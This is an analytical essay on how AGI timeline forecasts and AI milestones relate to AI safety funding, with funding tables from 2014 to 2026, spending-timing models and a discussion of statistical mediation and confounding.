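In spring 2026 a LessWrong user charted forecasts from people who had made at least two. Forecasters had to give specific dates and some indication of uncertainty, and to use a definition close to AI doing most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. The user acknowledged being generous about definitions. The chart also includes the Metaculus community, whose forecasts are subject to the composition effect because its membership changes.

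| Period | Direction of most changes | Exceptions named |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Earlier | Tamay Besiroglu |
| 2025 | Later | Benjamin Todd |
| January–April 2026 | Earlier | None |

Metaculus dates also moved later in 2025, so newcomers to the site probably don't fully explain the shift. In early 2026, individual forecasters began moving their dates earlier, well before the Metaculus dates clearly did so that autumn. This change is more surprising, because none of the nine milestones falls in those months and GPT-6 Astra was still at least four months away.

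The chart can't show how quickly forecasters reacted to AI milestones. To make it readable, its creator rounded the time of each forecast to one of four dates: 2023 or earlier, early 2025, late 2025 and April 2026. A forecast made before ChatGPT and one made after GPT-4 could therefore appear at the same point. "None" in the last row covers only people who changed their forecasts, so anyone who looked at the same evidence and kept their forecast doesn't count as an exception.

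Kokotajlo and Lifland, who are both on the chart, also publish regular updates through the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Both had moved their forecast dates earlier by April 2026, and they moved them slightly earlier again in the group's August update. That update came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the model's release can't explain the August change.

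The group forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Its favourite method looks at how much faster AI makes the programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that they currently work at 2 times their unaided speed, that the gain over unaided speed doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to 20 times. In the simplest version of the model, the wait in months is

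5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

which means spring 2028. A forecast like this moves a little with each new measurement and doesn't need a famous release to change.

The August update also changed what the dates mean. All the forecasters now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. Their earlier supplementary materials implied that they allowed for slowdowns, although some already assumed none. A forecaster who had allowed for slowdowns would get an earlier date just by adopting the new assumption.

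### Forecasters who read one another

Many of these forecasts depend on other people's forecasts. Lifland drew on both Cotra and Kokotajlo. Shah noticed that his median was about 2040 in 2019 and became later after he read Cotra's report. Barnett partly followed other forecasters, and said he had tried to allow for the bandwagon effect. The creator of the 2026 chart also treated other people's changes as a reason to update.

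The size of the effect can be estimated in one case. Kokotajlo's own reading of surveys of Anthropic employees was that the gain from AI coding help was doubling every 3.6 months. He used five months instead, partly because he deferred to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The formula gives a wait of about 21 months with a five-month doubling time and about 15 with 3.6 months, so their opinions may have made his date up to half a year later.

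This kind of deference is often sensible, but it means that ten people moving together are not ten separate pieces of evidence. If the errors of *n* forecasters have an average correlation of *r*, their average is about as informative as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, an invented figure, that is fewer than two.

A grantmaker who shortens her AI timeline because a colleague persuaded her has as much reason to give sooner as one who shortens it because of GPT-4's test scores. But if forecasts spread through conversation, a funder's timeline might change months after the milestone that started the conversation, or without any milestone.

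## How much safety funding was there, and when was it committed?

AI safety funding grew from less than $2 million in 2014 to about $111 million in 2024, and funders expect to give roughly $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the early ones include some research inside AI companies, the 2024 one doesn't, and the 2026 one includes some work on pandemics and cyberattacks. Changes in definition can't explain a rise this large, but they can double or halve the figure for a single year, which makes it hard to tell whether funding rose after ChatGPT.

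### What does each figure count?

The figures for 2014 to 2016 come from *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, which tried to date money by when people did the work, not by when donors made the grant. In 2014 the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did nearly all of that work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and MIRI alone had a budget of $1.75 million, as much as the whole field had in 2014.

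The 2024 figure comes from a compilation of funders' grant records, last updated in January 2025. It covers research on risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and omits work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. It also omits what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

Definitions matter most for Coefficient Giving, because it gives far more than anyone else. The figure in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) covers only technical AI safety. The figure in its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) also includes security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field). Outsiders have also added up its public grants, most recently in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of funders from mid-2026. The table compares these figures in millions of dollars.

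| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 as a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | 46 | 157 | 3.4 |
| Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | 2.1 |
| Public grants, as outsiders counted them | 63.6 | 400 | 6.3 |

The last row combines two figures that were counted differently. The 2024 compilation included only grants for AI safety research, while the *Bulletin* included all public grants from two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Comparing the figures directly would make funding appear to have grown sixfold, but the funder says it doubled or tripled.

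The wider of Coefficient Giving's own figures, $351 million, may be incomplete. It seems to leave out grants for AI policy, although Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* lists policy safeguards among the organization's aims.

Newer funders use broader labels. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, funds what it calls AI resilience. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* divides this into protection against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. Only the safety of AI models clearly counts as AI safety as the earlier totals define it.

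### The yearly figures

The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. Dashes mark gaps, not zeros.

| Year | Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Other philanthropies | Governments | Company-linked funders | Total | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | – | – | – | – | 1.75 | Spending |
| 2015 | – | – | – | – | 3.28 | Spending, including companies |
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | 6.56 | Spending, including companies |
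| 2017 | – | – | – | – | 10.5 | Forecast of spending |
| 2018 | – | – | – | – | – | |
| 2019 | – | – | – | – | About 40 | Donors in the effective altruism movement |
| 2020 | – | – | – | – | 10–50 | Rough estimate |
| 2021 | 11 (one grant) | 19.6 (two gifts) | – | – | – | Large single items only |
| 2022 | – | 32 (FTX Future Fund) | – | – | – | One funder, February to August |
| 2023 | 46 | 34 | 10 | – | About 90 | Grants, main funders only |
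| 2024 | 63.6 | 24.7 | 10 | 12.9 | 111.2 | Grants |
| 2025 | 351 | About 135 | – | 0 | About 490 | Commitments, wider definition |
| 2026 | Over 1,000 | About 530 | 36 | About 250 | About 1,800 | Expected commitments, wider definition |

The 2017 forecast was, in its author's words, "a very loose guess", and it left out a research centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning. The estimates for the next few years are no firmer. 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate about $40 million for 2019, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. These estimates are too imprecise to show whether funding doubled or halved in 2020, the year of GPT-3.

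Records from 2023 onward are good enough to compare individual funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) makes smaller grants, often to individuals.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46 | 63.6 |
| SFF | 30 | 13.2 |
| LTFF | 4.3 | 4 |
| Sum | 80.3 | 80.8 |

Together, the three funders gave almost exactly the same amount in 2024 as in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Open Philanthropy gave about $18 million more and SFF about $17 million less. The 2024 total is therefore larger because of other funders, including two new ones linked to AI companies and some small ones that the 2023 row leaves out. The 2024 total is about $111 million using Open Philanthropy's grant records, but it would be about $216 million using the larger of Open Philanthropy's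 own figures for that year.

For 2025 and 2026, the table combines Coefficient Giving's wider figure with the best guesses in the *Bulletin* for most other funders. These include Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, at $60 million in 2025 and about $350 million in 2026, and Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, at $30 million and $100 million. The second Longview figure is an extrapolation. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026, and the *Bulletin* doubled the difference to cover the full year:

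2 × (266 − 89) = 354

If several large donors gave in the spring, donations will be lower in the second half of the year and the estimate will be too high. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* gives a figure of over $50 million for 2025, but describes work on nuclear weapons as well as AI, so the money may not all be for AI.

SFF gave about $34 million to 89 organisations in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classified these organisations using their websites. It put the AI share between $28.2 million, counting only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, counting every organisation that does some AI work. The table uses the midpoint of about $29 million. This is about as much as SFF gave to AI in 2023, so the big increase in these years came from other funders. SFF plans to give $20–40 million across all its causes in 2026.

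The field's longer-run growth gives something to compare these increases with. Going from $6.56 million in 2016 to $111.2 million in 2024 takes average growth of 42% a year:

(111.2 / 6.56)^(1/8) ≈ 1.42

The two figures are defined differently, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a 40% rise in the year after a milestone would not be unusual for this field. Coefficient Giving doubled its giving in 2025 and plans to nearly triple it in 2026, and both increases are unusually large by that standard.

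### New kinds of funder

Until 2023, most recorded safety funding came from a few philanthropists. Governments and AI companies then started their own funds. They usually announced these on a particular day, so the funds are easier to date than a foundation's yearly total.

| Date | Funder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2023 | UK government | £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT |
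| 25 October 2023 | Frontier Model Forum, an industry group formed by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | $10 million AI Safety Fund, mainly for ways of testing models for dangerous behaviour |
| 14 December 2023 | OpenAI | $10 million in "fast grants" for technical safety research |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion for health and AI resilience |
| 19 February 2026 | OpenAI | $7.5 million for the UK's Alignment Project |
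| 24 March 2026 | OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion in 2026, across all programmes |
| 21 July 2026 | Hewlett Foundation | $100 million over five years for emerging technology and security |

The UK taskforce's funding is the hardest to fit into a yearly total, because the announcement didn't allocate the £100 million to particular years and the taskforce's job included regulation and international coordination as well as research. The £100 million was worth about $125 million at the time, more than all the other 2023 funding in the table combined. One projection of the 2024 total counted $20 million for the taskforce, a rate at which the money would last about six years.

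That projection came to $189 million, compared with the $111 million later compiled from grant records. Nearly two thirds of the gap is there because the projection included $20 million for the taskforce and $30 million for work inside AI companies, and the compilation included neither. Much of the rest comes from the Future of Life Institute, whose giving was projected at $30 million and later estimated at $5 million.

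The UK's more recent funding is easier to classify. Its AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, set up the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund research on making AI systems act as intended. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had over £27 million (about $36 million) by 20 February 2026, when it awarded its first 60 grants. This figure covers outside research but not the institute's own staff, so it understates British government spending on AI safety.

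The OpenAI Foundation's pledges are much larger, but only part of them is for safety. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) dates the $25 billion pledge to October 2025 and reports that health would be a major focus in 2026. By mid-2026 the foundation was finalising a little over $130 million in resilience grants. The *Bulletin* extrapolates this to $250 million for the year, and the table uses that figure. Using the announced $1 billion would overstate the foundation's contribution about fourfold, and using the whole $25 billion would make every other funder in the table look negligible.

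The Hewlett Foundation (2026) initiative covers biotechnology and quantum computing as well as AI. Spread evenly, it comes to $20 million a year, but the share that will go to AI safety is unknown, so the yearly table excludes the initiative. It still suggests that large foundations outside the effective altruism movement have started to fund this kind of work.

### When is money "committed"?

Grantees often spend money well after a funder commits it. The funder's decision, its announcement and the grant's entry in a public database can also fall in different years.

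FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, secured its latest large round of commitments in 2025 but announced them on 14 January 2026, in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A timeline based on press releases would therefore put the $30 million in 2026, a year late. The compilation lists two company funds under 2024, $9.9 million for OpenAI's fast grants and $3 million for the AI Safety Fund, although they were announced in October and December 2023. Its yearly totals therefore make OpenAI's decision to fund outside research look a year later than it was.

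The announcement date is usually the best available estimate of when a funding decision was made, but the decision could have come weeks or months earlier. For example, officials may have negotiated a government fund for months before a minister mentioned it in public.

Funders also differ in how fast they can decide. Coefficient Giving reports approving $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. SFF follows a calendar, with applications for its 2026 rounds closing between April and July and recommendations due between September and November. An organisation with a new idea after GPT-6 Astra's rollout in September would have missed the deadline, even if SFF's donors were alarmed. A six-month delay at one funder may therefore be no more informative about its forecasts than a two-week delay at another.

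Grants databases add a further delay. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) estimated that Open Philanthropy's public database was missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks. Some of those grants would be added later, but not all. Jacco first concluded that grantmaking in the effective altruism movement had been falling steadily since 2022, but withdrew this after readers supplied more data. The corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 include unpublished grants, so they can't be compared with those for earlier years. The most recent year in a grants database will nearly always look too low, which could hide a rise in funding just after a milestone.

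Grantees don't always keep the money a funder commits. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and had committed about $32 million to AI safety by August. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and many grantees had to return donations made after 11 August. The $32 million may also be too high because the fund may not have paid every grant it announced.

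One of those grants gave AI Impacts $250,000 for its survey of AI researchers, so some of the money counted as safety funding paid for forecasts that might explain safety funding. The grant is too small to affect the totals, but it shows that the funder cared what the researchers forecast.

### One large grant can make a year

Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was about $1.67 million as of the compilation, but the median was $257,000. A few large grants therefore dominate the total, and whether one of them falls in December or January can change both years' totals. In 2021, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI about $11 million to spend over five years. Counting commitments puts the whole sum in 2021, while counting spending would put roughly $2.2 million in each of the five years.

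The grants of 2026 are much larger. Coefficient Giving gave $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That single grant is nearly as large as everything Coefficient Giving committed in the same area in 2024. The two other large grants in the same announcement cover several years each:

| Grantee | Commitment | Period | Per year if spent evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
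| Redwood Research | Over $70 million | 2 years | $35 million |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | 3 years | $23 million |

Together these add $138 million to the commitments for 2026 but only about $58 million a year to what the grantees can spend. Commitments are better for dating a change in a funder's views, since a funder who has become more worried can commit three years of money at once. But they exaggerate how fast the field's resources are growing, and they can make funding appear to fall the following year even if every grantee is still spending at the same rate.

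Funding commitments can be very uneven within a year. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. On 12 March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had written that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because some teams would spend their time starting new organisations that could absorb money later. Those plans must have changed, or gone much better than expected, within about five months. Monthly totals, unlike yearly ones, would show the jump in August and that it came before GPT-6 Astra began rolling out on 3 September.

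### Money counted twice

Funders often give to other funders, so adding up their grants can count the same money twice. In 2022 about 40% of LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, and in 2023 LTFF received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy and granted $6.67 million. The 2024 compilation avoids double counting by subtracting Open Philanthropy's grants to LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total.

Other overlaps are harder to remove. The National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of basic computer science, planned to give $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes money that goes to the UK's Alignment Project and makes up about a fifth of its total. The yearly table lists this $7.5 million under governments,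 although it came from OpenAI.

Counting by recipient can also count the same money twice. FAR.AI's $30 million includes money from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF that is already in those funders' own totals. The *Bulletin* acknowledges that some of its rows overlap but doubts that this changes the overall picture much. That is probably right for a total of $1.8 billion. In earlier years, when the whole field received less than $50 million, a few million dollars counted twice could have looked like real growth.

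### Budgets depend on donors' wealth

A donor who gives away a fixed share of their fortune gives twice as much when the fortune doubles. With wealth *W* and a yearly giving rate *s*, the yearly budget is

*G* = *s* × *W*

Shorter timelines might raise *s*, but *W* can change for reasons unrelated to when AGI arrives. In 2021, when cryptocurrency prices were high, two donors gave MIRI a total of $19.6 million, and the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth $665 million. The compilation leaves out the gift to the institute, which was six times the field's total funding in 2024 and which the institute has distributed slowly. FTX later collapsed, 19 days before ChatGPT came out. Safety funding therefore lost one of its largest new sources shortly before AI got its largest burst of publicity, so a flat total for the following year could reflect both a large gain and a large loss.

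Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was limited by how fast its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, planned to give. They intend to spend down their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures, and Berger (2025) wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that Good Ventures was nearing the level of spending this required. A grantmaker close to its donor's limit can spend more on safety in response to shorter timelines only by cutting something else or finding other donors. By March 2026, Good Ventures was eager to speed up its giving. Other donors had also contributed over $200 million to Coefficient Giving's 2025 total across all causes, more than double the year before.

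Since then, the success of AI companies has itself become a source of safety funding. The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge is about a fifth of the value of its 26% stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $130 billion in March 2026. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports Berger's projection that wealth from AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market as planned. Only a small part of that would go to AI safety, and Berger presents the figure as the output of a model, not a commitment. A successful AI release can therefore raise safety funding by making shareholders richer, without changing anyone's forecast.

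Funding may rise before the shareholders can sell. Coefficient Giving cites both shorter timelines and the prospect of new donors as reasons for growing quickly, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums well. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* makes a similar case for funding early-stage AI projects now, while acknowledging that future money is far from guaranteed. If the listings fail, some of the 2026 increase will have gone towards preparing for donations that did not arrive.

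Staff time also limits how quickly funders can adjust their spending. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main constraint on its AI work, and it has hired more people and reduced the approvals needed for most grants. A rise in grants may therefore reflect hiring from the previous year.

### What AI companies spend on their own safety teams

AI companies employ many of the people who work on safety but rarely publish how much they spend on this work. The 2016 estimate assumed about $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. At the end of that year, Google DeepMind had three or four full-time equivalents working on technical safety, and OpenAI and Google Brain had at most one or two each.

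The compilation of grant records includes a later estimate for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company. It uses the formula

yearly cost ≈ safety staff × median salary × 2

and arrives at about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Both the size of the teams and the multiplier are uncertain. The four companies might have had anywhere from 25 to 95 safety staff between them. The 2 is a compromise based on two nonprofits: MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times. Using Redwood's ratio would raise the estimate to about $53 million. The staff numbers date from around 2023, when Anthropic had 164 employees, so they say little about spending in 2026.

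Salaries also make funding totals hard to interpret. When a researcher leaves a nonprofit for an AI company, employing her can cost ten times as much, so a total that includes companies will show a large increase in funding even if she continues the same project. A total that excludes companies will show a cut instead. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to AI companies in 2016.

University research funding is even harder to estimate. The same compilation's estimate is about $1 million a year, excluding the National Science Foundation's programme. Its range runs from $220,000, counting only academics with ties to effective altruism, to $64 million, counting related work by others too. The UK's £117 million for doctoral training in AI, announced in 2022, includes responsible and trustworthy AI as one of many themes. Counting all of it as safety funding would make British public funding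 for AI safety appear to have risen sharply before ChatGPT.

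## What pattern would show that forecasts carried the effect?

If AI milestones affect safety funding partly through forecasts, funding should rise after timelines shorten, even without a famous release. It should also rise less after a famous release that doesn't change timelines than after one that shortens them. Such periods are discordant, because the expected change in funding depends on whether milestones affect it through forecasts or through headlines. Recognising a discordant period requires some idea of whether shorter timelines should raise or lower funding, and by how much.

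### Should shorter timelines raise funding?

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money that the effective altruism movement has earmarked for AI risk, estimated at about $4 billion. Every year she spends some of it on safety research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. The more research and influence she has built up when AGI arrives, the more likely it is to go well.

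If p(t) is her probability density for AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) is the chance that it goes well if it arrives then, and d is a discount for other catastrophes (2% a year by default), she chooses her spending to maximise

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−dt) dt

She shouldn't hold on to too much, because money still invested when AGI arrives has done nothing for safety. But she shouldn't spend it all at once either, because returns diminish. Cook guessed that doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much research, though he writes that he sometimes spent only five minutes on such guesses. In a simple case with no interest and a known arrival date, the best plan is to spend the same amount every year, which is 5% of the starting sum if AGI is 20 years away and 10% if it is ten years away.

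The full model gives these average yearly spending rates for 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's money:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

In every row, an earlier median means faster spending. The post's figures for the hard case vary slightly, ranging from 5% to 9% for the two later medians, so that row is approximate.

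The size of the response depends on how close the forecast date for AGI is. At medium difficulty, moving the median from 2050 to 2040 raises the best annual spending rate by two percentage points, while moving it from 2040 to 2030 raises it by 18. For a funder with $4 billion, each year the median moves closer adds about $8 million to annual spending in the first case and about $72 million in the second. A funder who followed this advice would barely change its spending when the forecast moved between two distant dates.

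*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a different model, in which all donors act together, set their spending once a decade and get some value from money left over after AGI. It reaches the same conclusion about the direction.

Shorter timelines can still be a reason to cut some budget lines. Suppose a training programme takes six years to produce researchers, and AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year. With a median wait of 20 years, there is an 81% chance that the researchers finish before AGI arrives. With a median wait of five years, the chance is 44%. In an alternate model, Cook and Corlouer give the funder a stock of things that grow, such as people, skills and trust. She can use up some of it on work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date, which they call "crunching". With a median of 2040 or 2050, she should crunch up to about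 3% of her stock each year. With a median of 2030, she should crunch 5–10%. So a shift from training programmes to quick projects would be some evidence for the forecast route even if total funding stayed flat.

In the models, shorter timelines don't always mean more spending. With some inputs, a funder who expects AGI soon should save, because she can do very little about an early arrival but a lot about a late one. In the alternate model, the heaviest crunching starts only after the most likely year for AGI. One commenter under *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer attribute it to the field's resources still growing faster than the probability of AGI is falling.

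These models also calculate how funders should spend, and funders may not spend that way. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders in 2022 were spending at most 3% of their money each year, less than any figure in the table. In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) estimated that a funder who switched from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones, and changed her spending to match, would do 40% better on the model's measure of success. Small changes in the weight she gave each view barely changed the best schedule. A funder could therefore agree with a two-year shift on Metaculus and reasonably leave her budget unchanged.

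Cook and Corlouer did quote a Metaculus forecast as a possible input to their model. On 6 October 2022, the forecast for the strong question had a median of 2040, with its middle half between 2030 and 2072. The model needs only two points from a timeline, and they noted that each pair of those three dates gives a different curve, so two funders could use the same public forecast and arrive at different budgets.

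### Separating the two routes

Let M be 1 if a milestone happened in a given period and 0 if it didn't. Let F be the number of years by which the funder's forecast moved earlier, and G the change in her funding in millions of dollars. Leaving out constants, the two routes are

F = a × M + error

G = c × M + b × F + error

Here *a* is how far a milestone moves the forecast, *b* is the extra funding for each year that the forecast moves, and *c* is the extra funding that a milestone brings when the forecast stays the same. Substituting the first equation into the second gives the total effect of a milestone:

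c + a × b

The part of the effect that comes through forecasts is a × b. With invented numbers, suppose a milestone moves the forecast four years earlier (a = 4), each of those years adds $5 million in funding (b = $5 million), and publicity adds another $30 million. Forecasts then account for 4 × $5 million = $20 million of the $50 million total.

The $50 million rise alone isn't enough to tell how much of the effect forecasts carried. It could occur if they carried all of it (*b* = 12.5, *c* = 0) or none of it (*b* = 0, *c* = 50). The table shows how much funding would rise in each case, in millions of dollars, again with invented numbers.

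| What happens | Both routes | Forecasts only | Headlines only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milestone, and forecast moves 4 years | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Milestone, but forecast doesn't move | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| No milestone, but forecast moves 4 years | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two middle rows help to tell the explanations apart. A hundred milestones that each moved forecasts by four years would help no more than one did.

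The usual test for a mediator comes from Baron and Kenny (1986). Here, it would require that milestones change funding, that milestones change forecasts, and that forecasts still predict funding among periods with the same milestones. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) showed that the first condition is unnecessary. Suppose a release adds $20 million by shortening forecast timelines, but removes $20 million by convincing some donors that governments will now handle the problem. Total funding would stay flat even though forecasts had an effect.

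The two equations also assume that a shift in the forecast has the same effect on funding with or without a milestone, which may well be wrong. A grantmaker who wants a bigger budget because her timeline has shortened probably finds her board easier to persuade in a month when AI is on the front page. Imai and colleagues discuss adding a term k × M × F to the funding equation. The effect through forecasts after a milestone is then a × (b + k). If k were 3, forecasts would account for $32 million in the example instead of $20 million.

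### Nothing else may move both

The calculation is valid only if nothing else moves both forecasts and funding. Imai and colleagues call their version of this assumption sequential ignorability. It requires that, after adjusting for known background differences, milestones are unrelated to other causes of forecasts and funding. It also requires that, among periods that have the same milestones after this adjustment, shifts in the forecast are unrelated to other causes of funding.

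Their main example shows how easily this fails. In a political psychology experiment, 136 students watched a news story that presented a Ku Klux Klan rally either as a free speech issue or as a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version cared more about public order and were somewhat less tolerant of the Klan's speeches and rallies. The experimenters thought that the greater concern for public order explained the lower tolerance. But they had assigned only the news stories at random, so a student's politics could have affected both how much she cared about public order and how she felt about the Klan, whichever story she watched.

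Studying AI funding is harder, because nobody assigns AI releases at random either. A boom in AI investment is probably the most worrying common cause. It pays for larger models, which may shorten timelines, and it makes AI shareholders richer, some of whom give to safety. Suppose forecasts have no effect on funding, and a boom moves them two years earlier while adding $30 million in donations. Someone who overlooked the boom would conclude that each year the forecasts moved earlier added $15 million.

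A researcher could adjust for the boom if it were unrelated to the milestone. But a famous release can help start a boom, and Imai and colleagues' result doesn't hold when a consequence of the milestone affects both the forecast and funding. Measuring the boom and adding it to the equations would then require a further assumption, such as that the milestone's direct effect on funding doesn't depend on the forecast.

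A common cause can also hide an effect, and the collapse of FTX may have hidden a response to ChatGPT. Cook and Corlouer estimate that FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had held more than half of the effective altruism movement's wealth of about $32 billion. In their model, a funder with a tenth of the money also spends a smaller share of it at first, so the collapse gave funders two reasons to spend less.

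Even a randomised experiment can't test this assumption directly. Imai and colleagues propose calculating how badly it would have to fail for the estimated effect to disappear. There is so little data on safety funding that a fairly weak hidden cause might be enough to make the effect disappear.

### Why yearly totals aren't enough

The yearly funding record has figures of some kind for 12 of the years from 2014 to 2026. These 12 points are far from independent, because both funding and forecasts closely resemble those of the year before. Even if they were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that unrelated series would produce one that strong only one time in 20.

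Suppose that the correlation between one year and the next is *r* = 0.7. A common approximation for the number of independent observations among *n* points is

n × (1 − r) / (1 + r) = 12 × 0.3 / 1.7 ≈ 2

Any two points lie on a straight line, so two observations cannot show whether forecasts and funding are related. The approximation that gives two observations strictly applies only to the average of a single series. For a correlation between two series that both have *r* = 0.7, the usual adjustment replaces *r* with *r*², which leaves about four observations. The correlation would then have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The funding equation also has two effects, *b* and *c*, to estimate from those four observations.

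Splitting the same 12 years into 144 months still gives only about two independent observations by the same approximation, because a yearly correlation of 0.7 corresponds to a monthly one of about 0.97 if it fades steadily. Monthly data are still much better for finding out what came first. The weak question's steepest fall and the launch of ChatGPT were more than seven months apart, but a yearly table puts both in the row for 2022.

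Another option is to compare year-to-year changes, which removes much of the shared upward trend. But the Metaculus questions opened only in 2020, which leaves six changes up to 2026. With so few points, the correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant.

### When the public forecast is a poor copy of the funder's

The forecast in the equations is the funder's own, but usually only the public one is available. If the public forecast equals hers plus random noise, the measured value of *b* shrinks:

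measured b = b × V / (V + N)

V is the variance of the funder's own shifts, excluding those caused by milestones, and N is the variance of the noise. If the shifts and the noise each have a standard deviation of two years, the measured *b* is half the true one. Noise this large is plausible, given how much the strong question's date fluctuated in early 2026 without a milestone.

The total effect of the milestone stays the same, so when the measured effect through forecasts shrinks, the measured effect through headlines grows by the same amount. In the invented example, the effect through forecasts falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the direct effect rises from $30 million to $40 million. If a study finds that headlines matter more than forecasts, a bad measure of forecasts may therefore be part of the reason.

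Newcomers can cause the opposite error. If people with short timelines join Metaculus after a famous release, the public forecast might move eight years while the funder's own forecast moved only four. The table shows both problems, with money in millions of dollars.

| Public forecast | Measured *a* | Measured *b* | Through forecasts | Directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the funder's | 4 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
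| Random noise | 4 | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Newcomers double the shift after milestones | 8 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| Both problems | 8 | 2.5 | 20 | 30 |

The last row matches the truth only because the two errors happen to cancel. In real data, nobody would know the size of either error.

Dated forecasts from grantmakers themselves would avoid most of these problems. Cotra's come closest, but there are only three of them.

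### Who pays for the forecasts?

Safety funding may also affect forecasts. Some funders of safety work also fund forecasting. The FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy each supported AI Impacts' surveys, and Open Philanthropy has also funded Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Funding can affect the forecast record, though there is no sign that these funders tried to choose the answers to the surveys they paid for. A funder who has just become worried about AI might commission a survey, so its results appear when concern is already high. Grants also bring people into AI safety, and some of them presumably forecast on Metaculus. If they have shorter timelines than the existing crowd, the funding moves the median earlier.

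Funders' own research can change forecasts too. Cotra's report, written inside a safety funder, changed an outside forecast when Rohin Shah read it and moved his median later. The forecast route predicts influence in the opposite direction, from forecasts to funders.

Safety spending might also affect how soon AGI arrives. Cook and Corlouer assume that it doesn't, but they point out that policies paid for by safety funders could slow AI development, or large safety budgets could draw attention and investment to AI. They expect that if AGI is close, the power to delay it will be too small to matter much.

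The best check is to see whether forecasts change before large grants, after them, or both. If forecasts shift toward earlier dates in the months after large grants as well as in the months before, at least some of the correlation probably comes from funding affecting forecasts, or from something else affecting both. Forecasts from people with no connection to safety funders would also help, though almost everyone who regularly forecasts AGI has read something that a safety funder paid for.

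### What bond yields can show and grants can't

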